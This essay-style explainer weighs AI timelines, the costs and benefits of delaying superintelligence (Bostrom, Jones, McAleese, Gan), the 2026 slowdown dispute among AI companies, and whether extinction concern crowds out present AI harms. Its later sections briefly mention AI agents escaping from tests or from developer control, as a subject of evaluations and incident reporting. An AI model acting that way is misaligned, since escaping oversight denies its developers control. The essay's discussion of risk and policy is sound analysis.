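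Even a large discount may not change what someone should do, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. If a ten-year project is three times as valuable as the best quick alternative, it is still worth much more after losing 44% of its value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He thinks people already working on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects such as founding organisations, training students and doing basic research.

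The main argument for preparing now is that each person would have more influence if superintelligence arrived early. Few people work on the problem now, so each is a large share of the total, whereas people preparing for arrival in 2050 will have many successors to help. An early arrival would probably also be more dangerous because society would be less prepared. Preparing for systems that resemble today's is easier, and work aimed at early arrival may still be useful if superintelligence comes late, while a thirty-year project won't help if it comes in three years. Ord accepts much of this. He thinks the neglect of AI safety today is sometimes a stronger reason for quick work than the risk that slow work will finish too late.

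Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to measure how much the timing of work matters. He compared AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with AI that comes "later", in 20 to 70 years. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth about ten times as much when added to the smaller total.

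In his first model, the value of extra work on early arrival, relative to later arrival, is the product of three ratios. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them and used the medians:

- how likely AI is to come soon rather than later: 0.22
- how well people can aim work at the early problem compared with the later one: 1.5
- how much total work the later problem will receive compared with the early one: 10

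The product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done today attracts more work tomorrow, and that this growth continues until AI arrives. The value of further work on a problem then depends on how much work it has already received. The median estimate was that the problem of later arrival had received three times as much work as the problem of early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work on early arrival is about two-thirds as valuable as work on later arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the models. He concluded only that people should probably do more about early arrival, and that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other.

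Even that is uncertain, because his colleagues disagreed so much. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. But the probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. Ord's current figures imply about a 60% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and 24% in the 50 years after that, which makes the first ratio about 2.5 instead of 0.22. With the other estimates unchanged, the models give about 38 and 7.5, so both now favour early arrival. The other estimates are certainly out of date, but their product in the first model would have to fall from 15 to below 0.4 to reverse the result.

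The same argument has reappeared over a shorter period. Ord gives a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives within 5 years and a 70% chance that it arrives between 5 and 100 years from now, a ratio of 0.29. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated a similar ratio when "soon" meant within 20 years. If "soon" now means within five years, Cotton-Barratt's two models with the old estimates give 4.3 and 0.86, which again support different conclusions. It therefore seems reasonable to do both kinds of work and to choose between particular projects on their merits.

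Safety work could also have less influence if superintelligence arrives early than if it arrives late. If it is almost impossible to make AI safe within five years, an extra year of work on that case may achieve nothing, and it would be better to assume that there will be more time. Cook and Corlouer found that this assumption was only occasionally the better choice in their model. It required a low chance of success at present, a big improvement achievable over the next few decades, and little risk of some other disaster in the meantime. Influence over AI developers also had to be either unimportant or not much more expensive later.

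Preparing for superintelligence to arrive late means planning for a world that may be very different. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies, the technology and the political order may all have changed. China might have invaded Taiwan, cutting the West off from its biggest source of chips, and unemployment might have made voters far more willing to regulate AI. A plan that depends on today's companies and officials is therefore poor preparation for 2040, and plans that seem politically impossible now may be worth developing.

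Preparing very publicly for an early date also carries a risk. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many people heard of it as a firm prediction. Ord expects some of them to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly. Cotton-Barratt thought that fear of embarrassment could also leave too few people willing to prepare for early AI. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will very probably look foolish afterwards.

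Ord wants governments, universities and charities in general to hedge more against the early arrival of superintelligence, which means giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks specialists in AI risk already do this, perhaps too much. Different advice for these groups makes sense because the world needs a sensible mixture of projects, and a single researcher or charity doesn't have to prepare for every possible arrival date.

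### Measures that don't depend on a date

Some campaigners think people spend far too much time debating when superintelligence will arrive. They argue that the danger is close enough to act on now, and that good measures should work whether it comes in three years or thirty. If someone's plans change with every new forecast, they say, the plans were probably too fragile. They also see people abandon promising projects that would produce results in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which often turn out to be worse.

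Preparing now makes sense when a measure is quick to put in place and useful whenever superintelligence arrives. Tighter security at AI companies, rules for reporting serious incidents, and emergency plans could all be in place within a few years, and would still be useful if superintelligence took decades. People with very different median forecasts for its arrival can support all three. Campaigners say the same of an agreement to delay superintelligence, although that would require much greater sacrifices.

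But timelines still matter for how fast to act and what to give up. On Ord's figures, waiting five years to start a three-year measure raises the chance of being too late from 10% to 36%. For the person who gives only a 3% chance within fifteen years, the same delay raises it by less than 3 percentage points, so she could reasonably deal with something more pressing first. Some of the most valuable preparations, such as training researchers or negotiating treaties, take many years, and anyone who drops them for being slow is in effect betting on an early arrival. So people can't avoid forecasts by choosing only measures that work at any date.

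## Could the same reasoning favour building superintelligence sooner?

If a small chance of an extreme loss deserves attention, so does a small chance of an extreme benefit. Superintelligence might cure most diseases or even stop people ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence could prevent those deaths, more people will die the longer it is delayed. Anyone who uses expected value to argue for caution has to count those deaths too.

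This reasoning counts against delaying superintelligence more than against preparing for it. Better security at AI companies and more safety research need not delay it. A large possible benefit strengthens the case for both measures, because a catastrophe would destroy that benefit too. Safety conflicts with building superintelligence sooner when making AI safer takes time.

### The price of a year

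About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. About 0.75% of people would then die during a one-year delay, so the delay would be expected to save more of the people alive today than it lost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

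When the risk is high, a year's delay can break even with a smaller reduction in risk, because an earlier superintelligence would save people only if it went well. The delay has to cut the risk by 0.72 percentage points if the risk is 5%, but by only 0.38 percentage points if it is 50%.

The lower someone thinks the risk from superintelligence is, the larger the share of it a year of safety research must remove to justify waiting for the sake of people alive today. If they put the risk at 50%, removing less than a hundredth of it is enough. At 5%, the year has to remove about a seventh of the risk, and at 1%, three quarters. So a person who expects superintelligence to be fairly safe has little reason to wait for the sake of people alive today, unless safety research is extremely productive.

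The assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death is optimistic. The table shows how the break-even point changes under other assumptions. It leaves out the small correction for the chance of success.

| If superintelligence goes well, it would | What counts | Risk a year's delay must remove (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | Lives of people alive today | 0.75 |
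| Prevent half of all deaths | Lives of people alive today | 0.38 |
| Give everyone ten more years | Their years of life | 0.15 |
| Stop ageing | Their years of life | 0.75 |
| Protect humanity from other disasters | Humanity's survival | 0.07 |

In the third row, someone who dies during the delay loses ten years, while the average person loses about 50 in a catastrophe, which includes the 40 they could already expect and the extra ten. If superintelligence stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would have as long to live as a child, so someone who died just before it arrived would lose as much as someone who died in a catastrophe.

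The last row is for people who care mainly about future generations. For them, the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7% over the next century from everything except AI, or 0.07% a year, so counting future people makes a delay about ten times easier to justify.

Delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to an extra year's deaths even if the new treatments it made possible were delivered slowly. If superintelligence took ten years to stop people dying, a one-year delay would turn the ten years into eleven. The delay would lead to fewer extra deaths only if ordinary medicine would have saved the same people anyway.

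### Bostrom's best launch date

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that long delays are a mistake. Much of his earlier work concerned future generations, but here he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The patient may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

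In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. Neither figure shows that launching at such a high risk would be sensible, because the model compares launching now with never launching, and waiting a few years might be far better than both.

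Bostrom's next model allows the launch to be delayed. Each year, safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, but people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lose more years of life than the extra safety work would save. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
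|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

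Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. Valuing the near future more than the distant future generally lengthens the wait, while assuming that life after superintelligence would be much better shortens it. One version of the model makes both assumptions and also assumes that each extra year of life adds less value as lives get longer. In that version, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone at launch is still 21%.

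These results exaggerate the harm of a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. That is more than three times the actual death rate, which is low because most people are decades away from old age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, safety work removes about 2 percentage points in the first year. That roughly matches the loss from waiting at Bostrom's death rate, so the best wait is only eight months. With the actual death rate, rising slightly as today's population ages, the same formula gives a wait of about ten years. If the risk starts at 5%, launching at once is still best.

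Bostrom argues that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, because he thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk, now 20%, falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year. If people could choose when to reach AGI in this scenario, they would do best to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years.

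This advice also depends on the death rate. At 0.75% a year, building AGI at once and then pausing for 1.3 years would leave about 89% of today's population alive on average. Taking five years to build it and then pausing for just as long would also leave about 89% alive, since the lower risk makes up for the extra deaths during the wait, so hurrying gains nothing in this example. If nobody pauses, hurrying does serious harm, leaving 80% alive compared with 85% for the slower route. Bostrom himself says that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another, which leaves none of them much room to pause alone.

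The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year is worse off with a year's delay unless it cuts the risk from superintelligence by nearly 10 percentage points, while a cut of 0.1 points is enough for someone with a 0.1% chance of dying. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would make the best date earlier. Many old people would accept a worse chance of survival for themselves to protect their grandchildren, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out.

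In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view behind the calculation on its own, but that it could be part of a better one. That seems fair, since most people care a lot about those already alive. But because the view is incomplete, his launch dates are not recommendations for anyone who also cares whether humanity has a future.

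### How much risk is growth worth?

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. Before turning to safety spending, Jones asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify.

In the 2023 working paper, he first supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. He estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from using AI for another year is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, and people should stop using the AI immediately.

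People should also stop using the AI eventually if the risk stays at 1%, because each extra dollar matters less as they get richer, while staying alive matters more. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would then be 55 times richer, but would have run a one in three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk.

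Jones then considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Satisfaction from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
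| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If extra consumption loses value quickly, even infinite wealth isn't worth a 10% risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve anyone's life. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because people gain years of life, which are also what extinction would take from them. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and even people who gain little from extra wealth should then accept an extinction risk of more than 25%.

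Giving the future more weight can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. For the middle row with infinite consumption, Jones finds that less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. This increase comes partly from population growth, since the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has less reason to accept the second result, though Jones shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even with a constant number of births.

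Like Bostrom's 97%, these limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better while people can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) summarised and extended *The AI Dilemma*, adding the option of pausing to make AI safer. He later found an error in the code that calculated the best pauses, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

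### Would an earlier arrival be more dangerous?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks which arrival date for superintelligence would give humanity the best chance of surviving all dangers, including those unrelated to AI. Some of these, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, are state risks, which build up each year that the world remains vulnerable to them. Superintelligence is a step risk, a danger that people face once, when they build it. If the step goes well, superintelligence could protect humanity from the state risks, so delay prolongs exposure to them, but it also gives people time to make the step safer.

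McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. A year's delay adds very little state risk by comparison. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the risk from all natural disasters combined at 0.0001 percentage points a year, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 0.001 percentage points a year each.

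The strongest reason to hurry is that superintelligence might protect people from other new technologies. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 0.03 percentage points a year, and his estimate for all risks except AI is only 0.07 points a year. On McAleese's estimate of research progress, delay therefore removes about 14 times as much risk as it adds. Delay would also benefit people alive today, for whom it is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by only 0.38 points when that risk is 50%.

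McAleese admits that the estimate of 1 point a year is a guess, but it would have to be more than ten times too high before hurrying made humanity safer. The risk could start to fall that slowly once people have solved the easier problems. If it is down to 3% and falls by only a fiftieth each year, waiting removes 0.06 points a year, less than the 0.07 that other dangers add. Binder (2021) used this kind of comparison in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

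McAleese treats AI as a single step, but systems already in use can be dangerous too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that slowing development keeps each system in use for longer. This increases the risk from operating it, while the risk from developing its successors stays the same unless people use the extra time to make them safer.

Gan's main example starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. At full speed, the company needs another 18 months to build AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator wants to keep the danger below a fixed level each month, but allows only 12 months of delay because a rival would catch up after that, so the company has 30 months in total. It has to make its final system 57 times safer, which takes about 17 months if it puts all its computing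 power into safety research. If that research is only half as productive, it takes about 34 months, so the safety research alone would overrun the deadline.

The most promising policy in the example is to do safety research first and then resume development. It can cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Without an estimate of that, neither supporters nor opponents of a slowdown can say how long it should last.

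### How a delay could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could waste time or make things worse. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would do more good. If only some countries took part, development could move to less careful ones. An exemption for national security could shift development from companies to the armed forces, where outsiders would know less about it. A temporary ban could also become permanent and deprive people of the benefits of superintelligence.

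Another danger is an overhang. If a government bans large training runs for five years while chipmakers keep improving their chips, companies can suddenly train much more powerful systems when the ban ends, and society will have had no practice with the ones in between. Limiting the supply of chips as well would avoid some of this, but it would require far more enforcement.

These problems affect some delays much more than others. A leading company that uses a few months of its lead for extra testing doesn't need a new government agency, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A worldwide ban could last much longer and leave nowhere for reckless developers to go, but governments would have to detect cheating and might find the controls hard to remove. Bostrom's list shows that supporters of a pause need to say who would pause, what they would stop doing and when they would start again,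 but not that the average pause would increase the risk. He gives no probabilities for these failures.

### The dispute in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to pace the development of their most advanced systems. According to Gan, he argued that this could give safety research and testing another year or two. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a delay of one or two years has to lower the risk by about 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Anyone who thinks the risk is 20% or more might reasonably expect a reduction that large. But if the risk is only 1%, even eliminating it wouldn't make up for a two-year delay.

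Altman quickly agreed that companies should slow down, and Elon Musk supported the idea. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development. The US government was one of them, and the Associated Press reported later that month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

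Anthropic did not obviously slow down that autumn. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. At the end of the month, Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pre-training (the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities) until at least January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) gives safety and security as the reason.

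UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the delay was at least six weeks and that Anthropic was moving engineers from improving its models to safety and security. If the delay postponed superintelligence by six weeks, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points to benefit people alive today. It probably postponed superintelligence by less, since Anthropic continued smaller research projects and its rivals did not have to stop. The engineers' work could make AI safer even if superintelligence arrives no later.

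Amodei also wants a federal law that would require outside testing and let regulators block dangerous models. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the article, describes his proposal for a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as companies showed they could control more capable systems. They did not say what the government's role would be or what would happen to companies that broke the limit.

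Both proposals would allow AI to keep improving, which makes them closer to Bostrom's short pauses than to a permanent ban. But Amodei wants to slow down before AGI clearly exists, while Bostrom expects a pause to achieve the most after that point. According to Gan, Amodei answers that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, some of the rapid progress Bostrom expects after AGI may be available now.

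Opponents of a slowdown also raise practical objections. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, though Nvidia would lose orders if it did. Some critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law might treat an agreement between rivals as a cartel. A new law could remove that obstacle, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

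## Does concern about superintelligence come at the expense of present harms?

Laws on superintelligence need hearings, votes and public support, and many critics think politicians should devote these to harms that AI is already causing. The Boston Globe's *AI’s future worries us. So does AI’s present* (2023) describes how Randal Quran Reid spent nearly a week in jail, accused of stealing purses in a state he had never visited, because a facial recognition system misidentified him. Scientific American also lists deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. These harms have identifiable victims and don't need to be forecast.

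In 2023, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, made an early version of this objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics can't study every danger, and that people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. Making extinction a global priority would therefore take attention and money from efforts to address surveillance, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they accept that superintelligence could cause human extinction. But they consider this extremely unlikely, and expect to see it coming, because an AI could do without humans only after people had automated mines, factories and power stations.

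Critics repeated the argument in 2026, after warnings from AI company employees. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe argues that regulating "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology we have. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns that panic will drown out sober discussion, though it calls for experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

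Richards and colleagues also claim that concern about extinction can hinder work on known harms, but that concern about known harms doesn't hinder work on extinction risk. But their argument assumes that attention is finite, which means a hearing that spends an hour on biased hiring software has an hour less for superintelligence. Their claim holds only if work on present harms also removes most of the danger from superintelligence, or if that danger is negligible.

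The objection combines three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, the second is that it diverts money or legislation from those harms, and the third is that it serves the companies building AI.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

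The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
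| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement about each kind of harm, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A rough calculation from Study 3's published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

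The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim is untrue. That conclusion is too strong, because participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, while a committee chair has to choose which one gets a hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

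Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who want action on superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

### Money

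Spending on AI safety has grown quickly from very little. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on it in 2019. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, one grant-maker, Longview, directed over $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. If Longview keeps up that pace, and two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and SFF, give what they plan to, the three will spend nearly $500 million in 2026. That figure excludes spending by other funders and governments, and the AI companies' own research.

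Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres. That is about $1,500 for every dollar from the three funders. Lashkari cites an estimate that puts American spending on climate change at between $190 billion and $370 billion a year. Richards and colleagues use asteroids as an example of a danger that society sensibly spends little on. The United States planned to spend $300 million on asteroid defence in 2025, somewhat less than the three funders' total.

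These sums show that safety funding is far too small to have taken much from the economy as a whole, but it could still have taken a lot from work on present harms if that work depends on the same few donors. No figures show what those donors would otherwise have supported. Donors in effective altruism would probably have funded malaria prevention or animal welfare more often than research on facial recognition. Funding for work on present harms also continued after talk of extinction spread. In November 2023, five months after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society today.

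### Legislation

Many recent AI laws address present harms. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* cites the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI deepfakes. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also address present harms, and their delay was mainly due to late technical standards.

California's legislature considered laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks in 2024. Legislators introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them aimed at present harms, according to The Nation (2024). They also debated SB 1047, which covered disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or damage of $500 million or more. Some opposed the bill because it left out other harms, which the magazine compared to rejecting a wildfire bill because it doesn't deal with floods. The governor vetoed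 SB 1047 but signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks, SB 53, in 2025.

Where laws on present harms have failed or been narrowed, there are more direct explanations than talk of extinction. Kak and Myers-West, who run the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, blame lobbyists for weakening state laws. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* argues that such talk is a distraction, but also reports that the panic of 2026 led to little legislation of any kind, because lawmakers feared losing ground to China. So few laws about extinction passed that they can't have displaced much legislation on present harms, though debating them did take time.

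The evidence for distraction is stronger on the question of who sets the agenda. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In October 2026, Anthropic was offering federal lawmakers a draft bill that *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls a bad joke. According to the Politico report it quotes, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A law with those conditions would not have helped Reid. If Congress passes only one AI law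 this decade and it resembles this draft, the critics will have been right about legislation, regardless of what the surveys found.

### The companies' interests

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after raising concerns about AI's present harms. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of AI companies of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture". In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan similarly objects that Amodei paired his warnings with a request for an antitrust exemption, and points out that laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices already apply to AI companies.

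The companies are on record asking for favourable rules. But Amodei has also called for a law that would let regulators block dangerous models, so Khan's description of his plan as self-policing is incomplete. The companies' motives are much harder to establish. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so fast. That is an inference from the companies' finances, and a company could want to save money and also believe its own warnings.

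Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings are terrible marketing, because they invite politicians to halt data centre construction just as two AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. It adds that individual whistleblowers can gain from book deals and podcast appearances. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that much of the industry fought SB 1047. That would be odd if fear of catastrophe were simply good for business, since the bill was based on that fear. Critics can reply that the companies welcome the fear but not the regulation. Two fellows at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, came close to this view in The Boston Globe, where they wrote that talk of catastrophe, even if sincere, might be little more than free advertising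 unless regulation followed.

Companies can gain from warnings about superintelligence, but there is little evidence that this is why people give them. A bad motive also wouldn't make the danger smaller, just as burglary is a real risk even though alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of it.

### When one measure serves both

The two concerns compete when a foundation has one grant left to give, or when a bill can pass only if its sponsors drop half of it. A policy that addresses one concern can also set back the other. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the release of open models might help to contain a dangerous AI, but would make it harder for outsiders to inspect systems and for small companies to challenge large ones. The worst combination for efforts to reduce present harms would be a federal law that covered only catastrophes and also cancelled the states' AI laws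 on everything else.

Incident reporting can help address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) reports a surge in recorded incidents and argues that people understand too little about how AI causes harm. A public record could help a regulator find a biased hiring tool and also show that AI agents are getting better at escaping from tests. But this depends on what companies have to report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives an example of an incident that would fall outside the EU's reporting duty because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to close part of this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. A reporting threshold of 50 casualties would be worse for both purposes, since it would miss wrongful arrests as well as small failures that might warn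 of a large one.

Bias audits and evaluations for dangerous behavior use different methods but share some requirements. An auditor tests a hiring tool for bias by comparing how it treats different groups of applicants. Testing whether a model would try to escape takes very different skills and a secure computer system. Both the auditor and the tester need a legal right of access and independence from the company, and one agency could provide these. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose an agency that would require safety testing, protect personal data and encourage competition. They accept that laws for a few leading AI companies may be necessary, but consider such laws wholly incomplete.

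### When do present harms come first?

A person who cares only about people alive today could still put superintelligence first, depending on the odds. Suppose the US government has $100 million left to spend. It could fund a programme against AI fraud and discrimination that prevents $1 billion of harm, or it could fund research on making superintelligence safe. With the cost-benefit method used earlier, 330 million American lives at $10 million each are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so the research is worth

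P × R × D × $3.3 quadrillion

where P is the chance of arrival within, say, 20 years, R the conditional risk (here, of killing everyone) and D the share of it that the research would remove. The table shows how high P must be before the research does more good. It ignores discounting and deaths from other causes, both of which would raise the figures.

| Share of the risk that $100 million removes | Conditional risk 1% | 5% | 20% |
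|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Present harms always first | 61% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Present harms always first | Present harms always first | Present harms always first |

Ord's forecast gives about a 60% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at only 30%, and the risk if it arrives at 5%, should fund safety research if it would remove one part in 10,000 of the risk, but not if it would remove only one part in 100,000. Jones's baseline assumption about the first dollars spent on safety implies a reduction of only about one part in a million. At that rate, present harms take priority in every case in the table, even if superintelligence is certain to arrive.

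The thresholds also depend on how much good the alternative does. If the programme against fraud and discrimination prevented $10 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, every threshold would be ten times as high. The thresholds would triple for someone who thinks an injustice, such as jailing an innocent man, is three times as bad as its assigned monetary value. If only people alive today count, the late arrival of superintelligence matters little, because most of them would already have died of something else.

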